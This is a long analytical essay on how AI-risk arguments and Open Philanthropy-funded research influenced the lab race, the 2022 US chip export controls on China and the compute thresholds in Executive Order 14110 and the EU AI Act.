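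AI was already on the organisation's agenda when Bostrom's book came out. Karnofsky's staff had begun a brief investigation in January 2014, months before publication, and by June he guessed that useful work was going undone and hoped to make the cause a priority. He skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

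Karnofsky was wrong about how the book would be received, and its reception changed his mind more than its argument did. Public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. The critics' objections did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. If the experts had a strong rebuttal, they had good reason to present it when a bestseller annoyed them.

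A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, moved Karnofsky further. Open Philanthropy sent two people and called the event a "major update", because many experts afterwards signed an open letter supporting research on AI's risks. In early 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. By September it had raised the priority of AI and was considering a full-time hire, according to GiveWell (2015), the charity evaluator that then housed it. At first, it committed scarce senior staff to AI more than money. Its plan for 2016 assigned AI one full-time researcher, Daniel Dewey, and a significant share of the time of Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead.

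The signs that persuaded Karnofsky were not independent. Musk committed $10 million to research on AI risk after the conference, but he had already been recommending Bostrom's book for months. FHI researchers took part in the conference, and Beckstead had come to Open Philanthropy from FHI, where Dewey had also worked. Karnofsky saw part of this problem and named an "echo chamber" as one of the dangers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That spring his staff asked to talk to 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few well-known researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk.

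### The 10% estimate

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) also described how his priorities would have differed without this view, which decision-makers rarely do. He wrote that AI "would probably still be a focus area", but he would not have ranked it as highly. The estimate therefore had little influence on whether Open Philanthropy worked on AI, but a good deal on how much time its leaders gave it.

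He gave two reasons why 20 years mattered. Philanthropy often takes decades to build a field, so a danger 20 years away is already urgent for a donor. A short horizon also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that future AI would be so different from today's that any technical work done now would be useless.

Bostrom had little influence on Karnofsky's estimate. Karnofsky cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024. But he put little weight on surveys, because he thought respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young AI researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They listed the core problems that AI had not yet solved, and the list did not look especially long. Recent results also suggested that AI was advancing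 quickly. In an annual image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. Progress in deep learning would therefore have pushed Open Philanthropy towards AI even if Bostrom had written about something else.

The book's success could also have put Karnofsky off, because he looked for causes that other donors neglected. In 2015 he worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced everyone else too. He stopped worrying after his staff surveyed the field and found little work on the largest risks.

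In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky called his change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's work on AI, so whatever changed his mind probably changed the programme. The investigation was already under way, so a reasonable guess is that without the book, Open Philanthropy would have had a 35% chance of making AI a major priority by the end of 2016 and a 75% chance by the end of 2018. The book probably brought the decision forward by a year or two. The Carter report seems to have had a similar effect on the Nunn-Lugar Act, but early money matters more in a tiny field than in a programme that could not yet spend its budget.

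The priority lasted, and AI later became one of the organisation's largest areas of spending. People still dispute whether Karnofsky's view of the risk was accurate. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complains that the organisation thought AGI too distant and catastrophe too unlikely, and that these beliefs controlled its funding. A commenter who had worked at a group it funded replied that the organisation had taken seriously a nontrivial chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did, and that this was a great call in hindsight. Given how far AI has come in the ten years since, the commenter seems right about that, and starting early was a good decision even if the estimates behind it were too cautious.

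### What FHI says about its own influence

In FHI's final report, Sandberg makes fairly modest claims for the book. He writes that it "helped spark a global conversation" about AI, and he credits the institute with noticing early that AI projects might race each other. He also concedes that people outside FHI did most of the field-building on many topics.

The report is useful for tracing contacts. Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, where the organisers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Russell gave the keynote at another FHI conference in September 2013, so the endorsement that impressed Karnofsky came from someone who already knew Bostrom's circle. Neither visit proves that anyone changed his mind, and Hassabis had already founded DeepMind before he came to Oxford.

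Sandberg's narrative never mentions OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that the book did not matter there, since an institute that warned against races has little reason to claim credit for a new competitor. He does report two large grants from Open Philanthropy to FHI, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although the university's limits on hiring left much of the second unspent. The grants confirm that FHI's ideas had persuaded a donor, but they are no evidence that the ideas were right. The report also cannot establish what donors or founders would have done if FHI had never existed.

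In the Future of Humanity Institute's interview summary *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, one of the institute's own researchers, supports expanding the field but argues that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many careers they had redirected. Even if the arguments are flawed, the spending would have some value, because research on making AI reliable is useful for other reasons, but the money and careers are not evidence that the arguments are right.

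### Did the warnings speed up the race?

The most serious charge against this work is that it helped to create the danger it described. The charge needs three premises:

1. Warnings about superintelligence led people to found or fund labs that were trying to build it.
2. Because of those labs, AI advanced faster, or more companies competed at the front, than would otherwise have happened.
3. The extra speed and competition raised the risk of catastrophe by more than the labs' safety work lowered it.

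OpenAI is good evidence that warnings can lead people to start labs, and the early history of Yudkowsky's institute also suggests this. Some people in the field expected this effect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalls a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this secret, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and get into it without being convinced that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection of a confidential event, but the outcome the speakers feared is fairly close to what Altman had proposed in 2015.

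The usual reply is that capable labs would have arisen anyway, and this is partly right. By 2014 Google had both DeepMind and its own Google Brain team, Facebook had announced an AI lab in 2013, and Baidu was building one in Silicon Valley. These companies could see that AI might be profitable without any arguments about superintelligence. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Some of the people who did OpenAI's early work would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, such as Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk recruited from Google.

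The reply is much weaker on timing. Google had built conversational models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened them to the general public. ChatGPT's success pushed Google and others to release products and spend money sooner, perhaps by a year or two. The reply is also awkward for anyone defending the book's record, because if OpenAI made little difference since others would have built the same things, then inspiring OpenAI was not much of an achievement.

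FHI researchers had used mathematics to study whether more competition raises the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In a version with two teams, each has a skill level, c, and chooses a caution level, s, between 0 and 1. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, but caution slows a team down, so the team with the higher c − s wins. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, is how much each team would hate to see the other win.

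Let the leader be ahead in skill by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can catch up by choosing s − Δ. Cutting corners in this way pays for the follower when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its caution down to about Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, that limit is 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If the enmity rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A new lab that starts close behind the leader also raises the risk, because it shrinks the lead.

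OpenAI was a strong new competitor, and Musk, one of its founders, found the thought of DeepMind winning unbearable. Unlike the teams in the model, real companies release many systems and can learn from small failures before a large one. The model's numbers therefore mean little, but the direction of its result seems plausible.

OpenAI also employed many safety researchers and published methods that others adopted. Some of its staff, including Amodei and Olah, left and founded Anthropic, which does a great deal of safety research but is also another competitor at the frontier. Altman has argued that releasing models can reduce competition. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court record, he proposed releasing a small language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", partly to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. This follows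 the same reasoning as in 2015, that somebody will do it anyway, so it had better be OpenAI. When several labs reason this way, each helps make the prediction come true.

Open Philanthropy is less to blame than OpenAI's founders. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined the board, but others had already committed $1 billion. Its larger mistake may have been paying too little attention to the possibility that people who took the warnings seriously would respond by building the technology faster. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field, and that racing between institutions could lead them to neglect precautions. But when he listed his main reservations about the new priority, the harms he feared from publicity were premature regulation and hostile researchers, not faster development.

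## US chip export controls and the researchers who joined the government

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank on security and AI. It again feared premature regulation, writing in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that the think tank might draw officials to the subject too early. It went ahead because it expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice when they did. On October 7, 2022, the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from many of the tools for making them. Several officials who designed the policy had come from CSET.

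### What the rules restricted

The rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides which exports need a licence. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, they applied to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so the data-exchange threshold covered data-centre chips but not gaming chips.

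Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so the licence requirement was in practice a ban. The requirement applied to every buyer in China, including American companies with data centres there. It also applied to chips that had never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule lets the US government control goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

The limits on chipmaking tools depended on what a factory produced. Engineers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer chips, which have smaller transistors. Under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a Chinese-owned factory could expect to be refused tools if it made logic chips, which do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Memory chips had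 separate limits. The bureau decided case by case for factories in China that belonged to multinational companies.

American citizens and companies, among other "US persons", also needed a licence to support work at these factories. Toolmakers often keep engineers on site to maintain their machines, so a factory could lose expert help as well as new equipment. The rules also blocked American components for Chinese companies that wanted to build their own tools. BIS justified the rules by citing weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human rights abuses.

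### Why researchers wanted to control the tools

Very few companies can make advanced chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers that could make chips at 180 nanometres, the leading generation in 1999. They counted three at 5 nanometres, of which only TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were already producing.

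The tools came from even fewer places. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90% of the world market, and Chinese companies had about 2%. One Dutch company, ASML, made every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest patterns on silicon. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET concluded that China could not replace these tools for the foreseeable future if the three countries stopped selling them. They estimated that strict controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% with extra weight for more advanced chips. Another CSET brief proposed that the three countries coordinate their controls on lithography machines.

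Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, explained why controls on chipmaking tools had to come before controls on chips. If the United States bans only chips, Chinese buyers spend their money on Chinese chips, and Chinese factories can use imported tools to improve. Flynn's example was the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight, whose builders used Chinese processors after US controls stopped Intel from supplying its own. It became the fastest computer in the world for two years. But if China can't get the tools, it has to keep importing its best chips, and the exporters can refuse particular buyers, such as the army. Flynn therefore thought that AI chips were "not yet a promising target".

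CSIS draws a different lesson from the same round of controls. It says the ban on selling Intel's processors to military supercomputing centres failed because shell companies bought them on the centres' behalf. If shell companies can usually get around bans on particular buyers, only a ban on the whole country will work.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) took a position closer to Flynn's. Its options included controls on chips that foreign factories make with controlled tools, which resembles what the government later did. But it recommended that the United States "broadly permit" chip exports to China for peaceful commercial uses and not act alone where other countries could supply the same goods. The government went against both recommendations in 2022, when it issued rules that ended commercial sales of the best AI chips before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to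 join. So the published research supported the controls on tools much more clearly than the ban on chips.

### From CSET to the White House

CSET wrote to the government almost as soon as it was founded. Its *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) is a letter of January 10, 2019 to a senior Commerce official, answering a public request for comments. Commerce was therefore thinking about controls on AI before CSET had published much.

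In September 2020, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, testified to the House Budget Committee. His testimony, *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce* (Matheny, 2020), urged the United States and its allies to enforce controls on chipmaking tools and cited Khan and Flynn's paper. This is only weak evidence that the paper influenced policy, because the recommendation was one of many in testimony about AI and the economy, and the Budget Committee does not oversee export controls.

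The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had more authority. Congress created it in 2018, and Matheny was a member. In March 2021 it advised the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to block, as a rule, sales to China of tools that could make chips at 16 nanometres or below. Van Gerven pointed out in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China* that this would have covered an older type of lithography machine as well as EUV, the only type then restricted.

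By then some of the people behind this work had government jobs. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, names Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They joined the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and the White House science office. One of CSET's goals under its founding grant was to prepare people for important policy jobs, which fits Allan Dafoe's theory that research has its effect through people.

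Chivvis and Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), which traces how the chip controls were developed. McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's economics staff worked out where the supply chain was vulnerable and which legal powers they could use. A committee of senior officials approved the general approach in the summer of 2021, and an initial plan was ready by the end of the year.

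Then the plan stalled. The Treasury thought China would catch up whatever the US did, and would be easier to bargain with if it depended on American chips. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce secretary, was somewhat sympathetic to this view, and chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan. The NSC replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American suppliers, so the dependence would not last. President Biden sided with the NSC.

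In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he and his colleagues cared so much about chips because of scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how AI models improve with more compute. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, convinced him. OpenAI was founded partly because of warnings about superintelligence, and its research then supplied some of the evidence for the chip ban. Buchanan said that he and others had worked out the theory by 2020, and that getting the government to act on it was the slow part.

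Chhabra's account casts doubt on the official reasons. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that language model development had been a big focus in 2022, but that the easiest point to get across was that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. He said this was true, though not on a scale that export controls would really affect. If he is right, worry about weapons design made the policy easier to defend but would not have been enough to produce a ban this broad.

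These witnesses are describing their own achievement, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which campaigns for strong chip controls. Chivvis and Hsia warn that some of their interviewees may have exaggerated their own role. But Gregory Allen of CSIS, a different think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on this subject. The papers were also published before the policy, so nobody could have written them afterwards to claim credit.

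### Pressure that did not come from CSET

The Trump administration had started restricting China's access to chips before any of these researchers joined the White House. Its main target was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Bown (2021) recounts that the government could have used financial sanctions but chose to cut off Huawei's access to American inputs, especially semiconductors. The first attempt, in 2019, mostly failed because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which forced the company's chip design business out of the market for several years. The administration also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

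The US government also sought to restrict chipmaking tools, and pressed the Netherlands over ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch had already declined to renew an export licence for EUV when Khan and Flynn published their paper in April 2020, and the two called that decision a "commendable start". Ball (2025), a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told Congress that Trump had identified the problem of chipmaking equipment in 2019. The claim that CSET's 2020 papers gave the government the idea of restricting tools therefore fails a hoop test, because the papers would have had to come before the government's first efforts to do so.

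Congress was also moving toward tighter controls. *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, October 2020) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering further restrictions and that the Commerce Department had begun a broad review of its controls on advanced technologies. Both parties later welcomed the 2022 rules, and many Republicans wanted them to go further.

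According to The Wire China, the incoming staff had instructions to work on toolmaking controls as early as the presidential transition after the 2020 election, months before the commission's final report. So someone senior already wanted the controls, and may have hired researchers from CSET partly because those researchers wanted them too.

McGuire describes the two influences as complementary. The researchers noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain, and the Huawei case showed that the government had the legal means to exploit it. If both were necessary, each deserves full counterfactual credit. But a determined official who knew the Huawei precedent could probably have found the chokepoint by asking the toolmakers, so the research looks easier to replace than the precedent.

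### Existence, timing and design

Whether the research mattered depends on the part of the policy. Without CSET, the commission and the staff who came from them, there might have been a 50% chance of broad new limits on selling chipmaking tools to China by the end of 2022, and an 85% chance by the end of 2024. The research would not have been essential for long, because so many people in both parties wanted such limits.

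The ban on AI chips is different because few people in Washington cared about large AI models in 2021, the economic departments were sceptical, and the ban would cost one of America's most valuable companies a lot of money. Without the research and the people it brought into government, a reasonable guess is that a similar ban had a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2022 and a 65% chance by the end of 2024. The chance rises because ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the rules, and many more officials would then have seen the case for a ban. On these guesses, the research and the people it brought in were very likely necessary for a ban in 2022, and probably advanced it by a year or two.

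Two events outside the research affected the timing of the controls. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a powerful new Nvidia chip that was about to enter full production. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The plan had been waiting since late 2021, and without the exercises officials might have argued over it for several more months.

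Some features of the controls suggest that the research influenced their design. When Nvidia disclosed the limits on its chips on September 1, 2022, critics raised the same objection as Flynn, that a ban on chips alone would give the market to Chinese designers. The full rules in October addressed this objection by restricting chips, design software, chipmaking tools and components for those tools together. The 16-nanometre limit also matches the commission's advice, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the industry changed its transistor design at about that size and another team could easily have chosen the same limit. Khan and Flynn had proposed 45 nanometres for lithography machines.

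The plan for China may have influenced a decision about Russia first. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reportedly asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. In February 2022, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia, months before the China rules appeared.

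It is harder to judge how much Open Philanthropy's grant contributed to this. Matheny had already run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, and he and Buchanan would probably have been strong candidates for government jobs without the grant. Khan's career is better evidence that the grant mattered, since he published his detailed work on chip supply chains at CSET and then joined the NSC in April 2021. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million.

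### Jacobin's account and its dates

In May 2023 the socialist magazine Jacobin presented much of this story as a scandal. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* calls longtermists, who put great moral weight on the far future, "key players" in the 2022 controls. A 2024 follow-up, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, says the rules looked as if CSET had carefully directed them.

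Jacobin correctly described the main route of influence well before most of the insiders spoke, identifying Khan, Flynn and Matheny, their papers and testimony, and the moves into the White House. Matheny had worked at FHI and had written about human extinction. The circle was also as small as Jacobin suggests. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a report on government powers over AI, with Dafoe and others. Its acknowledgements list Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy.

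Some of Jacobin's dates are wrong or don't support its argument. It dates the commission's long report to 2019, three years before the rules, and cites it as evidence that longtermists had been pressing Congress since then. European Sanctions' *US Commission recommends enhanced China semi-conductor export controls* (2021) dates the report to March 2021, 19 months before the rules and after the new administration had started work. The commission published an interim report in 2019, which may explain the mistake. Jacobin also describes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, as one of CSET's most significant advocates of restrictions. But he joined CSET in February 2022, after the initial plan was complete, and the testimony Jacobin quotes came after the rules.

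"Carefully directed" is too strong, because CSET advised against a general ban on AI chips in its papers, and several departments fought over the plan for months before the president settled the dispute. Jacobin also treats the rule's language about weapons and supercomputers as a sign of CSET's influence, but the Obama administration had blocked exports of processors for China's military supercomputers in 2015, before CSET existed. Buchanan argues that the controls make sense without any belief in human-level AI. His argument is self-serving, but it explains why so many people who had never heard of longtermism supported the controls.

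### What happened to the controls

Nvidia soon found a way around the chip limits, which applied only to chips with both high calculating speed and fast connections. It kept the calculating speed of its best products, slowed their connections, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by judging chips on both total performance and performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. Raimondo's department had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip about as good as the A800, but the White House and the other departments refused. Buchanan now says the 2022 rules should have used performance density. The gap reduces the value of having acted early. The controls came out before ChatGPT, but the chip ban had little effect until a year later, when AI was front-page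 news and many more officials might have supported a ban.

The limits on tools also depended on other countries. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight*, China alone would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Both countries agreed in January 2023 to join, but adopted weaker rules than Washington wanted. Talks sped up after the United States acted, which partly vindicates its decision to go first. Khan's warning about acting alone was still reasonable, because nobody could be sure the allies would follow.

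In December 2024, officials also limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, they issued the AI diffusion rule, a complicated system for controlling AI chip sales worldwide. It was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries, but it also restricted what American companies could sell to friendly countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

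Trump's officials at first tightened the limits on China by banning the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the Biden rules had allowed. In August 2025 Trump reversed the ban in return for 15% of the sales revenue. In December he went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an H100 with better memory, and even the 2022 rules would have blocked it. Khan had warned a few months earlier that unlimited sales of a cut-down version of Nvidia's next-generation chip would amount to cancelling the export controls.

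The government also lost many of the people who understood the controls in 2025, when it closed the NSC directorate that had designed them and BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Influence that depends on a few officials is easy to lose when they leave. The written rules lasted longer. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 did not propose removing the existing controls, and it called for new ones on components for chipmaking tools. In March 2026 Chivvis and Hsia still found the administration's strategy towards China unclear.

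### Did the controls help?

The controls reduced the number of good chips that China could buy, though by less than a complete ban would have. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of the company's sales fell from 21% to 13%. To keep its 21% share, with Nvidia's other sales unchanged, China would have had to spend nearly 80% more in 2024 than it did. Part of that gap is due to extremely fast growth in American demand rather than the controls. But the figures also leave out part of the controls' effect, since the chips that China could legally buy were worse.

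China could not easily make up the difference at home. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, told Congress that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If one developer had all 200,000 and each achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a large model. But a shortage on this scale would limit how many companies could train such models and how many users they could serve.

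It is less clear that the controls held back Chinese chipmaking. In January 2021 Khan put China's most advanced production about six years behind the leaders. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put China's best chips about five years behind in December 2024. These are rough estimates of slightly different things, but they suggest the gap hardly changed. Chhabra argues that China's progress should be compared with how far it would have got without the controls, and he expects the race would be much tighter without them. He may well be right, since the leaders kept improving and China had to keep up with fewer tools, but the estimates alone can't confirm it.

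China kept buying large amounts of chipmaking equipment. It had stockpiled tools before October 2022 because it expected controls, and Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, says that exports of these tools to China doubled after the rules came in. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that the national limits stopped only the most advanced tools, and that toolmakers went on selling China vast quantities of slightly older ones. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. McGuire returned to Congress in November 2025 and argued in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) for stronger controls on tools, the part of the policy that CSET's researchers had wanted most. Khan and Flynn's prediction that China's capacity would shrink was never properly tested, because the rules were much narrower than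 their proposal.

Enforcement was another weakness. Smugglers moved chips into China, and in October 2024 news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of diversion, but Nvidia profits from sales that stricter enforcement might stop. Buchanan concedes that the best argument against the controls was that the government might not be able to enforce them, because BIS has long been underfunded.

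The Treasury objected that controls would push China to build its own chip industry. The 2022 rules probably did add urgency, but China was already trying. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that a 2006 Chinese government plan called for self-sufficiency in chips, and that Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Chhabra dates the turning point to the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, after which it was unwise for Beijing to depend on American technology.

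The export controls hurt US relations with China, but less than they might have. China retaliated over time by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which gave it something to trade for chips in 2025. But Biden and Xi still met in Bali five weeks after the rules came out, and their meeting led to a private channel between senior officials that helped calm later crises.

Slowing China down was never the final goal for funders who care mainly about preventing catastrophe. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races more likely. People from Open Philanthropy's own think tank later helped Sullivan reach the policy he announced in September 2022, that the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies instead of trying to stay only a couple of generations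 ahead.

A larger lead could still make AI safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the leader's caution is limited to its lead divided by the enmity. Suppose export controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. The limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if they also raise the enmity from 0.4 to 0.5, but falls to 0.4 if they raise the enmity to 0.75. The controls reduce the danger only if they raise the lead by a larger proportion than they raise the enmity.

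Even then, somebody has to use the lead for safety. Buchanan says the lead only gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time, though he was thinking mostly of adopting AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Being ahead of China gives an American company little room for caution if its closest competitor is another American company.

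## Compute thresholds in law and where the numbers came from

The chip export rules of October 2022 limited how fast a chip could calculate. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which applied a related idea to AI models. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for the AI Act. Researchers had already discussed such thresholds, and one paper had used 10²⁶ as its example. Policymakers therefore seem to have taken the concept from existing research without first hiring the researchers.

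### How to calculate training compute

A language model contains a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

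Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one. Meta would have crossed 10²⁶ if it had trained the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

### Why researchers chose compute

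In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, argue for using training compute in regulation. Their main reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail.

A company can also estimate compute before training starts, because it plans its parameters and tokens in advance. It therefore knows whether a rule will apply, and a regulator can demand precautions such as strong cybersecurity during training. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company might deliberately get a lower score on a particular test without making its model much weaker, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, the model gets worse.

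Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most startups. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms building the most advanced systems at five to ten, few enough for a small government office to know them all.

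Heim and Koessler also say that outsiders can verify compute, which is too optimistic. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) found no existing method for verifying whether someone is training a large model. Cloud providers could report their customers' compute use, but that would not cover a company that owns its data centres.

### From a trend line to an executive order

Researchers used training compute to measure AI progress before governments used it to set legal thresholds. In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. They chose compute partly because it is easier to quantify than better algorithms or data, and they did not propose a legal threshold.

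*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) came much closer to a threshold. Its 24 authors came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere. They wanted safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to report to the government, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. These rules required a legal definition of such models, and an appendix lists several options without choosing one. The simplest is to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". The appendix later suggests exempting developers below the same level, and a footnote estimates that reaching it would cost nearly $100 million or more.

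The paper also named the main weakness of its example, which is that algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. It suggested a threshold that falls by formula as new models score better on standard tests, much as governments adjust payments for inflation. It also raised the concern that someone could further train an openly released model that was just below the threshold. Biden's order allowed the Commerce Department to update the threshold, but it included no formula and no rule about open models just below it.

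The order came out less than four months after the paper, so the claim that the paper influenced it passes a hoop test. The same claim fails for *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known general work on the subject. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their co-authors published it in February 2024, after the order, so it could have influenced only the later laws. It explains why compute is a useful lever for governments, and warns that better hardware and software will weaken that lever.

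The paper had personal links to the government. Jade Leung, one of its main authors, had earlier written about government powers over AI with Saif Khan, who joined the White House in 2021. Kevin Wolf, another author, was a former official at the Commerce Department, which companies had to notify. These links are only weak evidence of influence, because nothing public shows that Leung or Wolf passed the number on.

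The order itself gives no reason for 10²⁶. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, quotes several people on the number but does not identify who chose it. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, said only that the measure emerged in "good faith" before the order. (The story also describes 10²⁶ as a speed per second, when it is a total.)

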